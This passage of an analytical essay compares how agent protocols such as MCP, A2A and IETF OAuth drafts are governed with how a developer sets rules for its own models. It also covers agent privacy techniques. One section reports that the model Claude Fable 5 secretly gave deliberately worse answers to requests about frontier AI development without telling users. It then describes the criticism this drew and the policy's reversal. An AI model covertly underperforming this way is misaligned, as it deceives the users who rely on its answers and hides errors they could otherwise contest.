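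Model Context Protocol lists two Lead Maintainers and six other Core Maintainers. Seats belong to individuals, so a maintainer who changes employers keeps the role. One stated reason for this is to prevent capture by any single organization. But both Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work at Anthropic. They appoint and remove the other Core Maintainers, and only they can propose a change to the governance rules. Such a change needs two-thirds of the Core Maintainers, which is six votes if the Lead Maintainers are counted. The other six therefore have enough votes to abolish the Lead Maintainers' veto, but they cannot propose that change.

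None of this is evidence that the two have misused their position, which is one that founders of open-source projects often hold. Python's creator held a similar position until 2018. The elected five-member council that replaced him can have at most two members from the same employer, but MCP has no such limit.

### What the foundation controls

Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025, the day the foundation launched. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, runs the Agentic AI Foundation. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025 (Linux Foundation, 2025), and A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026.

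The transfers matter because an open license doesn't settle who owns a project's name or chooses its direction. *AGNTCon + MCPCon 2026* (McDaniel, 2026) describes a talk in which the foundation's technology chief, Manik Surtani, argued that neutral governance stops one competitor from redirecting shared infrastructure or closing part of it off. For MCP, the protection is partly legal. The project is now a unit of LF Projects, LLC, a Linux Foundation company. LF Projects must approve any change to the project's governance, and its policies cover the project's trademarks. Contributions to the specification are openly licensed, so anyone could copy it and develop a rival version, though probably not under the same name.

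The foundation doesn't vote on SEPs. Its governing board handles money and decides which projects to admit, while each project makes its own technical decisions. So the foundation's move into A2A didn't give MCP's maintainers any power over A2A. A2A's steering committee began at the Linux Foundation with a seat for each of eight companies.

Companies that want a say in the foundation itself have to pay. The Agentic AI Foundation charges these fees to companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation, and $5,000 to $20,000 more to those that don't:

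| Membership | Fee |
| --- | --- |
| Platinum, limited to eight members | $350,000 |
| Gold | $200,000 |
| Silver, 5,000 or more employees | $75,000 |
| Silver, under 100 employees | $5,000 |
| Associate, for approved nonprofits and universities | Free |

Each Platinum member gets a guaranteed seat on the governing board. According to NinjaTech AI, another member, the eight Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which leaves no Platinum place for a ninth company to buy. Associate members have no vote and no board seat. TechIntelPro reports that they include Consumer Reports, the University of Washington and the U.S. Army.

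The day after the foundation launched, a participant on a web standards mailing list called it a "pay for access" model. Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, answered that the World Wide Web Consortium and the Eclipse Foundation also charge fees, mostly to pay their staff. That is a fair answer about the fees, and they haven't kept companies away. Membership grew from 190 in May to 305 by the foundation's San Jose conference this autumn. But a company can also influence MCP without a board seat, by paying an engineer to work full-time on proposals until she becomes a maintainer. A two-person firm can't afford that, even if its membership is cheap.

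### The IETF's process

The IETF has no membership fee and no permanent veto held by two people. It also leaves a much fuller public record. This year its OAuth working group rewrote its charter, which defines what the group may work on, for the first time since 2016. The IETF published every step between 7 May and 4 June, including how each member of the steering group voted. One member, Mohamed Boucadair, asked whether the group would explain how to use existing OAuth features for agents, and approved a later draft once the group had dealt with his comments. MCP's maintainers must also record their decisions and supporting discussions, but they do so on a Discord server, where an outsider would find it harder to work out who held which view.

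A draft submitted to the IETF may go unread. George Fletcher, who had counted 32 recent drafts on agents and delegation, told the IETF meeting that one he had agreed to review had no substance. He worried that the same three people would do all the work. The group's chair wanted to see mailing-list discussion of a design and people who intended to deploy it before giving it meeting time. This resembles MCP's search for a sponsor, except that no single person has to agree.

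Anyone can upload an Internet-Draft, so the word "IETF" on its first page is little evidence of its standing. The following two drafts, for example, are not products of the working group. *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026), written by two Huawei employees, proposes that an agent collect all the scopes a job will need and request them together. This would spare the worker several consent screens, but she would have to approve deletion and sharing before the agent had found any invoices, which gives up the main benefit of step-up authorization. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), written by a team from Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, combines several existing OAuth extensions, including evidence of the user's consent.

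| Work on agents | Standing | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OAuth charter | Approved in June 2026 | Permits new mechanisms for agents acting for users, including across organizations |
| DAWN working group | Charter approved in October 2026 | How a client finds an agent |
| AUDIT | A session in November 2026 to explore forming a group | Records of who delegated what, and what the agents did |
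| Liu and colleagues | Individual draft | Combining OAuth extensions for agents |
| Jia and Peng | Individual draft | One consent for a whole job |

The IETF's most recent meeting took place in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. Flanagan, who attended, reports that the OAuth group held a joint session with WIMSE, which works on identity for programs running across several systems. They discussed whether an OAuth client identifier names a piece of software or one running copy of it. The difference matters if the worker's agent starts a second agent to handle the email, because both may be copies of the same software with different permissions. (A group called ATP also met that week, but the initials stand for Authenticated Transfer, and its agenda had nothing to do with AI agents.)

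DAWN went from a first session to an approved charter in three months, which is quick for the IETF, partly because the group took on so little. During the July session, Eric Rescorla, who co-wrote the IETF's guidelines on security sections, wrote in the chat that the plan would solve an easy problem and that there was "no plan to solve anything difficult". The group's charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (IETF, 2026), rules out managing agents' identities, evaluating whether to trust them and cataloging what they can do. DAWN would help the worker's host find a mail agent, but not decide whether to believe that the agent keeps no copies.

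A wider effort on agent communication had more trouble. According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, people at a July session strongly supported forming a working group but didn't support the proposed scope. By October, the DAWN charter referred to agentproto as a working group. The IETF can coordinate such work with MCP and A2A, but it has no authority over either project.

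*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) would address a question the firm will ask if the contract disappears: which agent deleted it, and on whose authority? In May, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session on the problem. The IETF declined on 6 July, but the topic got its session four months later. The architecture behind AUDIT, still a proposal, would use a set of audit records to link a user's intent to each delegation and action.

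### What identifying an agent reveals

Audit records of this kind could expose a great deal about the person behind the agent. Flanagan gives the example of someone asking an agent for a flight that suits her medical condition, stays under a set price and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. An airline that watched her browse would know only that she looked at flights. If the agent passes on her instructions to justify its requests, the airline could learn about her health, her budget and her plans to leave her job.

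The danger grows when several companies can match their records. Suppose the worker's agent uses one permanent identifier everywhere. Her pharmacy, her bank and a recruitment site could then combine what they know, even if none of them has her name. Login systems already have a way to limit this. An identity provider can give each service s its own identifier,

id(s) = H(k, s),

where k is a secret that belongs to her account and H is a hash function. Each service recognizes the agent when it returns, but two services that compare identifiers find nothing in common. They may still guess that they have the same customer from the timing or the contents of the requests.

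A service can also ask for less. If the mail company only needs to know that an agent may send one message, it has no reason to learn who employs the worker. The OAuth group is completing work on selective disclosure, which supports this. The issuer of a credential turns each fact into a hash,

dᵢ = H(saltᵢ, nameᵢ, valueᵢ),

and signs the list of hashes. The salt is a random number that prevents anyone from guessing the fact by trying likely values. The agent reveals one fact with its salt, the mail company recomputes the hash and looks for it in the signed list, and the other facts stay hidden. The issuer's signature looks the same each time, though, so an agent that wants to avoid being recognized across services needs a fresh credential for each.

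Both techniques make auditing harder, because auditing requires someone to connect the steps. The charter that Kühlewind and a colleague proposed includes work on privacy-aware auditing, so they are aware of the conflict. A reasonable compromise would leave the records that connect the steps with the worker's firm. The firm could then trace the deletion of `supplier_2017.pdf` from her request to the drive, while the mail company would keep only a record of the message it sent.

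Companies also have commercial reasons to want agents identified. Flanagan points out that an agent that compares prices and buys without seeing an advertisement threatens some companies' business. Amazon wants shopping agents to identify themselves, which makes them easier to help but also easier to exclude.

Model-level constraints don't require the agent to identify itself to anyone, but they raise their own privacy problem. When the model runs on the developer's machines, the developer receives the whole context, including the invoices, and may use other programs to check it for misuse.

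### Governments and national standards

NIST, the US standards institute, doesn't write agent protocols. In early 2026 it asked the public for advice on securing agents, published a concept paper on their identity and authorization, and announced an initiative to support industry standards. Its guidance is mostly voluntary for private companies, but federal agencies often have to follow it, which gives their suppliers a reason to follow it too. A NIST profile that required access tokens with narrow permissions could therefore have more effect than stronger wording in MCP.

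European influence on the protocols is clearest in credentials. According to IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), the OAuth group will coordinate with the EU Digital Identity Wallet to keep their formats compatible. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are also writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. These standards cover areas such as risk management, and a company could meet them with or without MCP.

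Chinese companies use the shared protocols as well as proposing changes to them. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei uses A2A to connect Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, to the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to phone assistants in the same way. A safety rule in A2A would therefore reach Chinese phones through a protocol that Google started and an American foundation hosts. This is an advantage over a rule trained into Claude or GPT, which reaches only the people who use those models.

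### When one developer decides

Anthropic writes the principles it trains Claude on and can change them without consulting anyone outside the company. Developers sometimes consult the public. In 2023 Anthropic worked with a nonprofit to collect principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained an experimental model on them. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed a similar number of people worldwide and revised some of the rules for its models. In each case the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

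Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, became a test of how far users accept this. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a safeguard against using the model for cutting-edge AI development, such as building systems to train large models. When the safeguard detected such a request, Fable 5 gave a deliberately worse answer without notifying the user. The restrictions on cybersecurity and biology instead passed the request to a less powerful model and notified the user.

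The safeguard relied on more than the model's training. Anthropic's later statement refers to classifiers, so separate programs evidently helped to pick out the requests. But Anthropic controlled both the classifiers and the model, and users couldn't inspect either.

Anthropic did disclose the safeguard, in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. (Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* states that the documentation didn't mention the restriction, but Goldman quotes the passage.) Without that paragraph, outsiders would have struggled to find it. If somebody sampled ordinary requests at random, the number n needed for a 95 percent chance of meeting the safeguard even once would satisfy

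1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ = 0.95,

which gives n ≈ 10,000. Even then, the tester would see only a disappointing answer. People who worked on AI would have met it far more often, but they too would have had trouble telling a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake.

Critics, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety, objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model underhandedly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while undermining everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the case that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly.

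The security argument for hiding such a safeguard is that a visible refusal prompts determined violators to reword their requests. Anthropic had said it wanted to avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms. But secrecy also hides the classifier's mistakes. A medical researcher whose request was wrongly flagged wouldn't know to complain or switch to another model. The IETF similarly objected that wiretapping functions undermine everyone's confidence in a system even when nobody uses them. Even users whose requests the safeguard never affected now had reason to wonder whether it was behind each poor answer they received.

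By the next day Anthropic had apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible, but it kept the restriction. Users who trigger it now learn that the model has refused or that a weaker model is answering.

### What the procedures change

| | MCP | IETF | A developer's own model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may propose a rule | Anyone, but a maintainer has to sponsor it | Anyone | Outsiders can only make suggestions |
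| Who decides | Core Maintainers, subject to a veto | A working group, then the steering group | The developer |
| What outsiders can read | Proposals, the specification and recorded decisions | Drafts, minutes and individual votes | What the developer chooses to publish |
| How fast | Revisions 84 to 245 days apart | OAuth 2.1 has been a draft since 2020 | Fable 5's safeguard changed in about a day |

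The covert safeguard would have had little chance as an MCP proposal, because its opponents would have read it before it took effect. But no standards process would have withdrawn it in a day. The developer's speed depended on public anger, which is an unreliable way to correct errors because few reporters will cover a safeguard that, for example, makes an agent slightly worse at handling invoices.

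An open specification doesn't guarantee that servers behave openly either. MCP doesn't require servers to disclose that they have left files out of a search, for instance, so a server could give some agents worse results than others, and nobody could tell from reading the specification. A refusal with a status code is better because the agent can report it and the worker can ask someone to correct it.

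Customers have more choice among models than among protocols. A firm that dislikes what Anthropic trains into Claude can switch to another developer's model, probably within weeks, but leaving MCP over a bad rule would cut its agents off from the servers that everybody else uses. The difficulty of leaving makes the veto over MCP more important.

Moving a rule from the model to the protocol also leaves much of the decision with the same companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train leading models, make hosts that run them and hold three of the foundation's eight Platinum seats. They would have to agree on a protocol rule and give reasons that outsiders can read, which is an improvement on each company deciding alone. But they may share an interest in fewer prompts, or in security duties that a small competitor can't afford. The IETF's record makes it easier to notice when those interests shape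 a rule, though it does little for a developer who has no time to follow six working groups.

The office worker has the weakest position. She can't realistically sponsor an SEP or review a system card, and the foundation's one obvious consumer representative has no vote. Her firm has more control over its own drive. Its administrator can, without anyone's sponsorship, create an agent account that can't open the payroll folder.
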